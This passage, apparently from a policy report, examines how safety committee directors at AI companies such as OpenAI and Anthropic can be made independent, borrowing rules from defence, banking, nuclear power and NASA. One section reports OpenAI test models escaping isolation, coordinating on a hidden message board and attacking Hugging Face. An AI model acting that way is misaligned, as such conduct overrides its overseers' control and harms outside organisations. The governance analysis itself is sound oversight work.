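After the review, Altman rejoined the board and three outside directors joined it. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline may be the most useful of these changes for a safety committee, provided its reports go to directors and not just managers.

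### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI could not turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation if the attorney general of California or Delaware objected. On 27 October 2025 it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General that answers several questions the crisis had raised.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Investors therefore cannot vote out a director who blocks a release. The Foundation must also approve any new class of shares that could elect directors, with some technical exceptions.

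In safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware normally requires at a public benefit corporation. If delaying a release by two months would cost the company $3 billion, an Anthropic director may weigh that loss against the danger, but an OpenAI director may not count it as a reason for release.

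The rule excludes one reason for voting but doesn't restrict how a director votes. A director who privately worries about the $3 billion can say that an earlier release would help patients or students, and the minutes will look proper. The mission, to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to support either vote.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest tax filing left out the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier one. The change may have no legal effect, because the agreement preserves the mission as it stood in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including safe development and distribution.

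It also matters which decisions count as safety decisions. An earlier update from Not For Private Gain notes that the definition includes everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. It is less clear what else the definition covers. If managers propose running fewer monitoring checks because the checks use too much computing power, they could call the change a safety decision or a budget cut. If they call it a budget cut, the committee might never see it, and the company's board might think it can consider profits.

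The agreement leaves the company's own board to decide which outside directors are independent, and it doesn't require the board to publish its reasons.

The agreement's most valuable feature may be that someone outside the company can enforce it. California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". People who own no shares therefore have at least an elected official who can act for them, which they would not have with an ordinary public benefit corporation.

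That official has to learn about a problem before acting on it. The agreement provides for two meetings a year with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff. It doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would know most about a disputed release.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, as OpenAI Report Card points out. If the company's board approves a risky plan, mostly the same people will review it for the Foundation, which can overrule the company only if they are willing to reverse their own decision.

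The agreement deals with this in part. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee must sit only on the Foundation's board, and so must at least one other director within a year. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair. The other seat was still empty when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, but Christiano's appointment that month filled it, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card calls it the bare minimum, and two out of 11 is a small minority.

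Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly to give away money.

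Overlap between the boards lets a charity's directors see the plans of the company they are supposed to control, but observers can get the same information without a vote on the company's board. Kolter may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives what its directors receive. Christiano also observes the company's board.

The agreement requires the Foundation to tell California before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not protect any member's seat. A charity has no shareholders, and boards can normally decide who sits on their own committees. Unless the Foundation's bylaws prevent it, the nine shared directors could replace the committee's members without changing its authority.

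### The Safety and Security Committee at work

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Kolter became chair. The agreement with California confirms the committee's power to halt a release and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

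The two delays are the best public evidence that a safety committee at an AI company can slow a release. The chief executive waited both times without complaint, so he presumably accepts the committee's right to make him wait. But we don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so it is hard to tell how much resistance the committee would meet in a serious dispute. A week's delay for one more test would annoy few people, and nobody has yet seen the committee cancel a profitable model.

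An incident that summer raised a different problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, runs roughly as follows:

- **12 May:** OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, began exchanging messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed but did not understand its significance.
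- **27 June:** Responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
- **Later in July:** About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

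The public does not know what the committee heard during those two months. It may have known nothing, or it may have asked sensible questions and received reassuring answers. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

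The models had not been released, so a power to halt releases would not have helped by itself. The committee's remit also covers how the company develops models, so it could probably have demanded better isolation. But to do that in June, it needed someone to tell it about the message board in May.

Not For Private Gain argues that the committee lacks the staff for such work. Its members are part-time directors. The campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If its chair sees the charity that way, the committee may find it hard to get a budget.

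The scale of the incident supports the argument about staff, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent one minute on each would need about 29 full working weeks. Two or three researchers working for the committee could sort through these and bring her the 50 that mattered. Without those researchers, she has to rely on a summary by the people whose work she is reviewing.

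By September 2026, OpenAI had also gone 17 months without updating its rulebook for releases, the Preparedness Framework, so it did not include the committee's power to stop a deployment. An employee who relied on the framework might not know that the committee could help.

OpenAI has since dealt with some of these criticisms. Christiano's appointment added a technical expert, and the company said in August that it would revise the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could become the second source of information that part-time directors need. OpenAI can redact confidential material from their publications and ask them to delay publishing, so it matters whether the committee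 sees the full findings and gets them directly from the assessors.

The company must also publish a report, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission. It had not published one by September, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain recommends that the report cover when the committee required delays, what staff and money the committee has, and how it learned of security incidents. Figures such as "three full-time researchers and a budget of $2 million" would be more useful than assurances of "appropriate support", because readers can easily compare them with next year's report.

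### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is run by people outside the company. When it announced the trust in 2023, it explained that public benefit status allows directors to consider the public's interests but leaves shareholders to elect them. Shareholders could therefore replace a director who put the public first with one who didn't.

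The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no vote on general shareholder matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this stock lets them elect and remove four directors.

This protects a director well against the managers. If the four directors the trust elects vote to halt a release, the founders cannot remove them at the next shareholders' meeting. In theory, the four could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders could still keep him on the board, because they control the other three seats.

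The trustees cannot halt a model themselves. If they thought the board was about to approve a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them with others who would vote differently. Either would be slow if the release were only days away. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself, though its members may be easier to replace.

The trust should have five trustees but had one vacancy in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security.

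These four people have reputations and incomes that do not depend on Anthropic, which is desirable. However, none of them made a career in AI, and at least two have demanding full-time jobs, so they will need help to tell whether a director is asking good questions about a model. Anthropic could fill the vacancy with someone who can read a safety report without help.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Under the arrangements it announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the managers gradually lose control over appointments. But people who choose their successors tend to choose people like themselves, so the founders' first choices could influence the trust for a long time. Law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.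 He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### The founders' single share

The seven founders get their 50.1% of the general votes from a special share called Class F stock. Issuing more shares to other people does not dilute it.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million non-voting shares is about 5% of the company. By these figures, Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, and the seven founders together own about 10% of them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which they would own about 2% of the company but still hold just over half the votes.

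That combination has advantages for safety. A founder with little money left in the company has less to gain from a risky release than an investor with a large stake, though someone who has spent a career trying to build a technology first may want to win for reasons other than money. The founders can also use their votes to protect a cautious policy from impatient shareholders, but they could protect a reckless policy equally well.

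The founders decide how their share votes only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

Employees other than the founders receive a further class of stock, Class E, which has no economic rights and carries votes only on "certain limited matters". An assessor should check the filing's "Description of Capital Stock" to see what these matters are, and especially whether employees can help elect or remove any directors. If they can, a director considering a halt may have to weigh the reaction of people whose savings are in the company's shares. Employees might also be the first to know that a model is dangerous, so giving them a vote could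 help a cautious director. Staff can also influence a board without special stock, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they reversed one of its board's decisions.

### Who can change the trust?

A director's seat is only as secure as the rules that protect it. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company presented the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. That is a sensible precaution with a new kind of institution, since the trustees might prove incompetent and would otherwise answer to almost nobody.

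An assessor needs to know whether the founders' special votes will count towards any such supermajority after the listing. Suppose the rule requires 75% of the vote. If the founders' 50.1% counts, they need only about half of everyone else's votes, rather than three-quarters. Counting the founders' votes would therefore make the trust much easier to weaken. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the present structure need substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that the founders could not rewrite it alone.

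Even a trust that no one can alter might not be enough. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued after the OpenAI crisis that it would still be hard to restrain the profit motive with inventive corporate structures (*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, 2023). A frontier AI company needs enormous sums of money and a few thousand employees whom its rivals would gladly hire. Investors can withdraw their money and employees can leave, whatever the charter says about who elects the board.

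This doubt applies with some force to Anthropic, whose contracts with suppliers already make a halt expensive. With a public listing, investors' reaction to a halt would also show in the share price within minutes. But many people presumably joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might support a halt that OpenAI's staff would have opposed in 2023. No one can know until a board tries it, but the trust at least prevents the founders from simply voting out the board majority afterwards.

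### Companies where founders elect everyone

At some other AI developers, founders can choose the whole board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of them at Alphabet, in both cases through shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. An outside director at any of these companies may have no ties to the founder and pass the exchange tests, but she keeps her seat only as long as the founder wants her there. Investors have largely accepted such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, the shares of such technology companies have beaten comparable ones by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That is a respectable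 argument for letting founders run companies, but it concerns returns to shareholders. If a founder with this much control insists on a release, an outside director can do little more than try to persuade him against it.

### Terms to check before she joins

An assessor can find most of a director's protections in the charter, the bylaws and the committee's written terms. The candidate should ask for these documents before she accepts, while the company still wants her to join. The table gives weak and strong answers. Which answers count as strong is a matter of judgement, and a small company may not be able to give all of them.

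| What to check | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The founders or the managers' allies can remove her at any time | Only people outside management can remove her, for misconduct, and they must publish their reasons |
| Term | One year, which the board may renew | A single term of about six years |
| Committee seat | The board can move her to another committee | She keeps the seat for her whole term |
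| Documents | Slides from the chief executive's office | Full test results and incident reports as well as the summaries |
| People | Managers arrange her conversations with staff | She can call any employee, and any employee can call her |
| Staff | She borrows people from the teams under review | The committee hires its own researchers and sets their pay |
| Legal advice | The company's general counsel | A lawyer whom the committee chooses |
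| Timing | She first sees a model in the week of its release | She gets reports from the start of training |
| Silence | The release goes ahead unless the committee objects | The release waits until the committee approves it |

The last row is easy to overlook. If silence counts as approval, managers gain from sending 600 pages the evening before a deadline, whereas if the release has to wait until the director responds, they have a reason to send the pages early and answer questions quickly.

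Directors who can contact any employee may undermine managers by calling engineers at random, and may pick up one team's grievances against another. A sensible committee would normally tell the chief executive whom it has spoken to, but keep the right not to when an employee fears punishment. The committee's own staff also need watching, because any who hope for jobs in the company's research department depend on the company for their careers, as a director with the same hope would.

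Written rights may also go unused. The candidate should ask current members when they last received bad news from someone other than a manager, and when they last asked for a document the company did not want to hand over. If nobody can remember either, she should find out why before she joins the board.

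## Borrowing independence rules from defence, finance and nuclear power

In some industries, lawmakers and regulators have written independence rules because a company's failure could harm people who own none of its shares. These rules go further than the exchange tests in several respects. Their results are mixed, and the strictest depend on an official who can punish the company. An AI company could still copy parts of these rules without a new law.

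### Defence contractors with foreign owners

When a foreign company buys an American firm that does secret work for the US military, the new owner might obtain classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Under section 117.11 of title 32 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the firm can lose its access to classified work unless it satisfies officials that this risk has been dealt with.

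The remedy depends on how much power the owner has. If a foreign investor holds too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. An owner that effectively controls the firm may keep a minority of the seats. The strictest arrangements, the proxy agreement and the voting trust, transfer the owner's votes to government-approved American citizens with security clearances. These proxy holders or trustees exercise the owner's powers, except that the owner remains entitled to the financial benefits and may keep a veto over a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the firm.

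New proxy holders, trustees and outside directors must be "completely disinterested individuals with no prior involvement" with the firm, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Unlike the exchange tests, this rule has no time limit, and it also covers ties to the owner. Paul Christiano would fail an equivalent rule at OpenAI, because he worked there until 2021.

The owner nominates these directors and the government can turn them down, according to the Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018). The agency, which then ran the system, planned to reject anyone who already sat on more than three other boards, unless there was a good reason for an exception. It expected directors to report any new role that would take more than 250 hours a year, or about five hours a week. It also planned to assess directors regularly and, after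 giving them a chance to respond, withdraw its approval from those who could no longer do the job.

The manual in force at the time let the agency approve a nominee who was not completely disinterested, such as one whose involvement with the firm was long past. Holland & Knight's *Final Rule Revises National Industrial Security Program* noted that a new rule that year did not expressly mention such exceptions, and section 117.11 has none for people with old ties to the firm. The agency's willingness to allow exceptions suggests that a total ban is awkward even in an industry with many retired officers and officials to choose from.

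The approved directors sit on a permanent security committee with any directors who are officers of the firm and hold clearances. Managers select the firm's security officer, but the committee's chair must approve the choice and any replacement. Officials meet the committee at least once a year. The chair sends them an annual report that describes every breach of the agreement and explains any change in key directors.

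An outside director at a foreign-owned firm can complain to a government that can take away the firm's classified work. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn companies that a problematic outside director is hard to remove because she may tell the government that the owner is exerting improper control. This is a problem when the director is lazy or quarrelsome, but the same protection would help a director who had just blocked a profitable AI release.

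Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works, because its successes and failures tend to be secret. The agency concluded in 2018 that the directors' role could be much stronger, but its paper set out plans and gave no figures on how the directors had performed.

### Credit-rating agencies

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the grades, but the borrower usually pays for them, so a strict agency can lose customers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress found that inaccurate ratings of complex investments had "contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risks" and damaged the economy in America and abroad. In 2010 it added rules on the boards of registered agencies (15 U.S.C. § 78o-7(t)).

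At least half of a credit rating agency's directors, and no fewer than two, must be independent. Independent directors may not accept any consulting or advisory fee from the agency, so the adviser on $10,000 a month who passes the stock exchange tests would fail this one. Their pay as directors may not depend on the agency's business results. They serve a fixed, non-renewable term of up to five years and must stay out of any discussion of a rating in which they have a financial interest.

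The rule on pay would presumably bar share options, which the exchange tests allow. But it restricts only what the agency pays a director, so as written it would let her buy the agency's shares with her own money.

The single term removes the hope of reappointment, which seems to have discouraged first-term directors in China from dissenting. The drawback is that experienced members have to leave. A committee of five with staggered five-year terms would replace one member every year, and its members would have served for two and a half years on average. That is little time to learn how a company tests its models, especially if the tests change every few months.

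Some of a credit rating agency's independent directors must be people who use ratings, such as the manager of a pension fund. They lose money when a rating is too generous, so the law gives seats to people who bear the risk. An AI company should not simply give seats to its customers, because they often want the most capable model as soon as possible. A closer equivalent would be someone who runs a hospital or an electricity grid and would have to cope with an epidemic or a cyberattack that a model had helped to cause.

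No official approves these directors, although the SEC supervises the agencies. The early record was not encouraging. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle SEC charges over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, including misconduct in 2011, the year after the law passed. Ratings might have been worse without the new rules. But borrowers still paid for their own ratings, and independent directors could not remove the agencies' temptation to rate them favourably.

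### Banks and their large customers

When a large bank fails, the losses can spread to depositors, other banks and the government fund that insures deposits. The Federal Reserve therefore requires a bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets to have a risk committee on its board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), the committee's only job must be to oversee risk. It must meet at least every three months, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms.

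A rule meant to protect the whole financial system mostly borrows stock exchanges' independence tests, and applies them only to the chair. The chair must not have worked for the company in the past three years, must not be a close relative of a recent executive officer, and must count as independent under an exchange's rules.

The more useful provisions concern the chief risk officer, who must report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. The company must also set this officer's pay so that it doesn't discourage an objective assessment of the risks. At an AI company, the head of safety testing could have the same reporting line and pay protection.

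Silicon Valley Bank's parent was large enough to need both a risk committee and a chief risk officer, but it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The bank failed in March 2023. In a review the next month, the Federal Reserve blamed the directors and managers for failing to manage the risks. It also found that government supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

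The rules for banks' audit committees take a more original approach by excluding large customers. According to the eCFR's *Audit committees*, this applies to insured banks with more than $5 billion in assets. The threshold was $3 billion until January 2026, according to Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds*. Guidelines in the eCFR define a large customer as a person or organisation whose "credit or other relationships" with the bank are so important that ending them would probably cause the bank material harm. Anyone who controls such an organisation also counts as a large customer.

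The NYSE's limit on business payments depends on how much the director's employer needs the company, while the bank rule considers how much the company needs the other party. In the earlier example, anyone from the cloud supplier passed the NYSE's test. If losing the supplier would cripple the AI company, the bank rule's wording would keep a person who controlled the supplier off the committee, but not the supplier's engineer, who doesn't control it.

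The guidelines also improve on the way most boards record their findings. Under them, a bank's board should approve written criteria for independence, apply them at least once a year and record the reasons for each finding in its minutes. If a director holds 10% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares, the board should decide whether this would interfere with her judgement and explain why. The committee should be able to hire its own lawyer without asking the board or the managers.

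The guidelines' test for consultants is stricter than the exchanges', but it is optional. Under that test, a director who has advised the bank within the past three years is not independent, however small her fee. A bank may instead use an exchange's definition for audit committee members, which has no look-back period for fees. A company that borrows the stricter test should leave out this alternative.

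Some small rural banks have told regulators that they struggle to find enough qualified people for their audit committees, according to *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* from the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits. Mid-sized banks need only a majority of independent members on these committees, and their regulator can relax even that in cases of hardship. AI companies also have few qualified candidates, but they can afford to search much more widely than a rural bank.

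### Nuclear plants and the pressure of deadlines

A nuclear plant can lose a lot of money each day it is shut down, while an accident could spread radiation far beyond the site. The best-known American independence rule for this problem applies to staff rather than directors. Appendix B to part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations requires that the people who check others' safety-related work have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out.

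Quality assurance staff must also report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as the regulations put it in a passage quoted in the NRC (2009) slides on quality assurance. That wording was still in force in August 2026, according to a copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The NRC does not approve each inspector, but its *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* shows that a licence applicant must explain how it will meet Appendix B.

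Suppose the head of safety testing at an AI company reports to the head of products, whose bonus depends on releasing a model by December. The tester may have no shares and no friends among the managers, yet still find it hard to ask for another month of testing. She could ask more easily if she reported to somebody with no deadline. Directors who pass every independence test will still make bad decisions if the people who write their safety reports are afraid to cause a delay.

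Appendix B has not always kept cost out of safety decisions, either at plants or at the regulator. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

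The regulation's wording about cost and schedule may also become less common. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants choose different quality-assurance standards. According to Balch & Bingham (2026), a law firm, the alternative would base the requirements on how important each part of the plant is to safety, and would reduce or end the NRC's oversight of some suppliers. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. An AI company that wants to use the sentence about cost and schedule should copy it into its own rules rather than promise to follow the regulation.

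### The technical authority after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. Engineers tried to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to keep to the schedule for building the International Space Station.

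The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. The authority would write the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as abnormal and would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

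The power over exceptions would be especially useful at an AI company. Managers who want to release a risky model can usually avoid openly overruling the testers by relaxing the threshold the model failed to meet, or by deciding that a worrying result was a fault in the test. If only the testers' chief or the safety committee could approve these decisions, managers would have to argue for them.

NASA adopted a version of the idea, and a launch dispute tested it in June 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another part of the tank that could shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

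One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But the person at the top heard the objections and had to take responsibility for rejecting them, which had not happened with the engineers' requests in 2003. After Columbia, the shuttles flew 22 more missions without losing another crew. Better inspections and a redesigned tank probably helped a good deal.

### PG&E's safety committee

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern and central California. In November 2018 one of its old transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company filed for bankruptcy two months later, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

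PG&E's board had a safety committee when the 2018 Camp Fire started. In 2019, as the company prepared to replace most of its directors, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the likely candidates included financiers who knew too little about running a utility safely. Those financiers might easily have passed the stock exchanges' independence tests.

California passed a law that July under which an electricity company can get a safety certificate only if, among other things, its board has a safety committee whose members have "relevant safety experience". If a fire leads to a dispute over whether customers should bear the cost, the state presumes that a company with a certificate acted reasonably until somebody raises serious doubt. Delaware's heightened presumption also rewards a company for its choice of directors, but it depends only on the directors' ties, not on their experience.

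PG&E's safety committee had relevant experience, and its members had a strong reason to take their work seriously. When the company left bankruptcy in July 2020, the state's utility regulator gained a six-step process for increasing its supervision of PG&E, which could end with the company losing its licence.

The fires continued at first. In September 2020 a pine tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. The regulator then began the first of its six steps, because PG&E had not concentrated its tree-cutting on the most dangerous lines. In July 2021 another tree touched a line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres. William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation for an earlier crime, still called the company a "continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in January 2022.

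Later results were better. PG&E began setting its lines to switch off within a tenth of a second of touching a branch. It reported that in 2022, lines with this setting in fire-prone areas started 68% fewer fires than the 2018 to 2020 average. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement was due to the safety committee rather than to engineers, regulators or the fear of another bankruptcy. The new directors also inherited thousands of miles of badly maintained lines, which no committee could have repaired in its first three months.

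### The rules side by side

The table compares these rules with the exchange tests. The entries on who approves the person cover only approval of the individual director or employee, since a regulator may supervise the company without vetting anyone.

| Rule or case | Danger | Who approves the person | What it excludes that the exchange tests allow | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned defence contractors | The owner obtains secrets or disrupts a classified contract | The government | Any earlier involvement with the firm, its affiliates or its owner | Mostly secret |
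| Credit-rating agencies | Generous ratings hide risks from investors | The agency's owners or board | All advisory fees, pay linked to results and a second term | Standard & Poor's paid a settlement over misconduct in 2011 |
| Bank risk committees | A failure spreads through the economy | The bank | Very little; it adds a need for expertise | Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 |
| Bank audit committees | Depositors and their insurer lose money | The bank, with written reasons | Large customers | Hard to separate from other bank rules |
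| Nuclear quality assurance | An accident releases radiation | The plant's owner | Staff whose position makes them put deadlines before safety | A near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002 |
| Shuttle technical authority | A crew dies | NASA | Any responsibility for cost or schedule | Its objection failed in 2006; no more crews died |
| PG&E's safety committee | Power lines start deadly fires | The company; the state checks the committee | Members without safety experience | Deadly fires in 2020 and 2021, then fewer ignitions |

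### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt most of these provisions without a regulator. It could forbid advisory fees and performance pay for members of its safety committee, appoint them for one fixed term, and exclude anyone who controls a business the company can't operate without. It could also give the committee its own lawyer and require the chair's consent before managers replace the head of safety testing. These measures would cost little compared with a single training run.

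PG&E's requirement for experience is harder to copy because it conflicts with the defence rule. Few people who understand advanced AI have no past ties to the companies that build it, so a lifetime ban on earlier involvement would leave a committee of people who cannot check what the testers tell them. The ban would work better for a member who judges conduct and procedure, such as a former judge, than for one who questions the science.

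A company that adopts these rules voluntarily can also abandon them. If the board writes them into its own policy, it can delete them the week before a difficult vote. They would be safer in the company's charter, or in an agreement that an outside body can enforce, such as the one containing OpenAI's promises to California.

The government's role in choosing and protecting the director doesn't transfer to AI companies. No American agency approves their directors on safety grounds, and none can remove a director who has stopped paying attention. The California Attorney General can take OpenAI to court, but their agreement leaves the choice of directors to the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to the defence system, because people outside the company's management choose and can remove four directors. But the trust can't cancel the company's contracts or revoke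 a licence if managers ignore those directors.

A government that buys AI could use its contracts as the Pentagon does, and refuse to deal with a company until officials had approved the members of its safety committee. That might work, but a defence ministry has a simple interest in protecting its own secrets. The officials vetting an AI company's directors might also want a powerful model before a rival country gets one, and could prefer directors who would approve it quickly.

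Regulators don't guarantee safety either. They were already supervising Davis-Besse, Silicon Valley Bank and PG&E when things went wrong, and they can lose their own independent advice. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline included a rule, planned for 30 September 2026, that would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI company that relied on a future regulator to vet its directors would still have to decide for itself whether they were fit to vote.

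## Writing the adapted standard and applying it to a candidate

The adapted standard below is a proposed set of written criteria for the members of a five-person safety committee, whose approval the company needs before it takes a catastrophic-risk decision. Committee members must meet these criteria and pass the exchange tests. Other directors need only pass the exchange tests, so the stricter criteria apply to few people, and the full board still runs the rest of the business.

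### The adapted standard

A bar keeps a person off the committee. A disclosure duty requires someone to reveal a fact but lets the member serve. A committee requirement binds the company or the committee as a whole.

1. **Decisions covered (committee requirement).** The company needs the committee's approval to release a model, use it internally, continue training after a safety warning, accept a security weakness or relax a safety threshold, if the decision could contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Any member may decide that this clause applies.
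2. **Pressures (disclosure duty).** Before each vote, the committee's lawyer records who wants approval, what they would lose from a delay, and which members have ties to them.
3. **Shares (bar).** Neither a member nor anyone in her household may hold shares, options or a share of the profits in the company, a rival AI developer or a major supplier, except through a diversified fund.
4. **Business ties (bar).** A member may not work for, or have a right to return to, an organisation that gets more than 5% of its income from the company, including gifts. The same limit applies to her own department. She also may not run or control a business that the company could not easily replace.
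5. **Career dependence (bar).** The company and its allies may not control more than a quarter of a member's expected income and research funding over the next five years, leaving out her committee fees. For three years after she leaves, they may not give her a job, a grant, paid work or another board seat.
6. **Social ties (disclosure duty and bar).** A member discloses her ties to everyone on the company's list of names. She may not vote on the work of anyone close to her, and may not serve at all if she is close to the chief executive, a founder who helps run the company, or the head of research. Two people are close if in the past three years they have lived or gone on holiday together, owned something expensive together or met privately about once a month.
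7. **Beliefs (disclosure duty and bar).** Each year, every member states in writing how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is and what evidence would change her vote. Her views disqualify her only if she has promised her vote or refuses to consider evidence.
8. **Balance and expertise (committee requirement).** At least one member expects serious danger from AI and at least one doubts it, and both can argue with the testers on technical points. Another member has experience of running investigations or hearings.
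9. **Term and removal (committee requirement).** Members serve a single six-year term. Only a body outside management may remove them, for misconduct or persistent neglect, and it must publish its reasons.
10. **Staff and advice (committee requirement).** The committee hires its own researchers and lawyer from a budget that managers cannot reduce. It receives full test results and incident reports when senior managers do.
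11. **Findings (disclosure duty).** The company publishes a finding for each member every year, and within 30 days of any important change. The finding names the people she is independent of and the decisions it covers.
12. **Changes (committee requirement).** The company may weaken or waive these rules only if the body that makes the findings agrees, and only 90 days after it publishes the change.

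The figures in the first clause come from the definition of catastrophic risk in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on advanced AI. The bill covers only harm that a model causes in certain ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The clause omits that list because a committee should not have to argue about categories while a release is pending. The clause also lets any member bring a decision to the committee, so managers cannot keep a safety question from the committee by calling it a budget cut.

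The 5% limit is Nasdaq's, extended to ordinary employees. The limit of a quarter on the dependence ratio is a guess.

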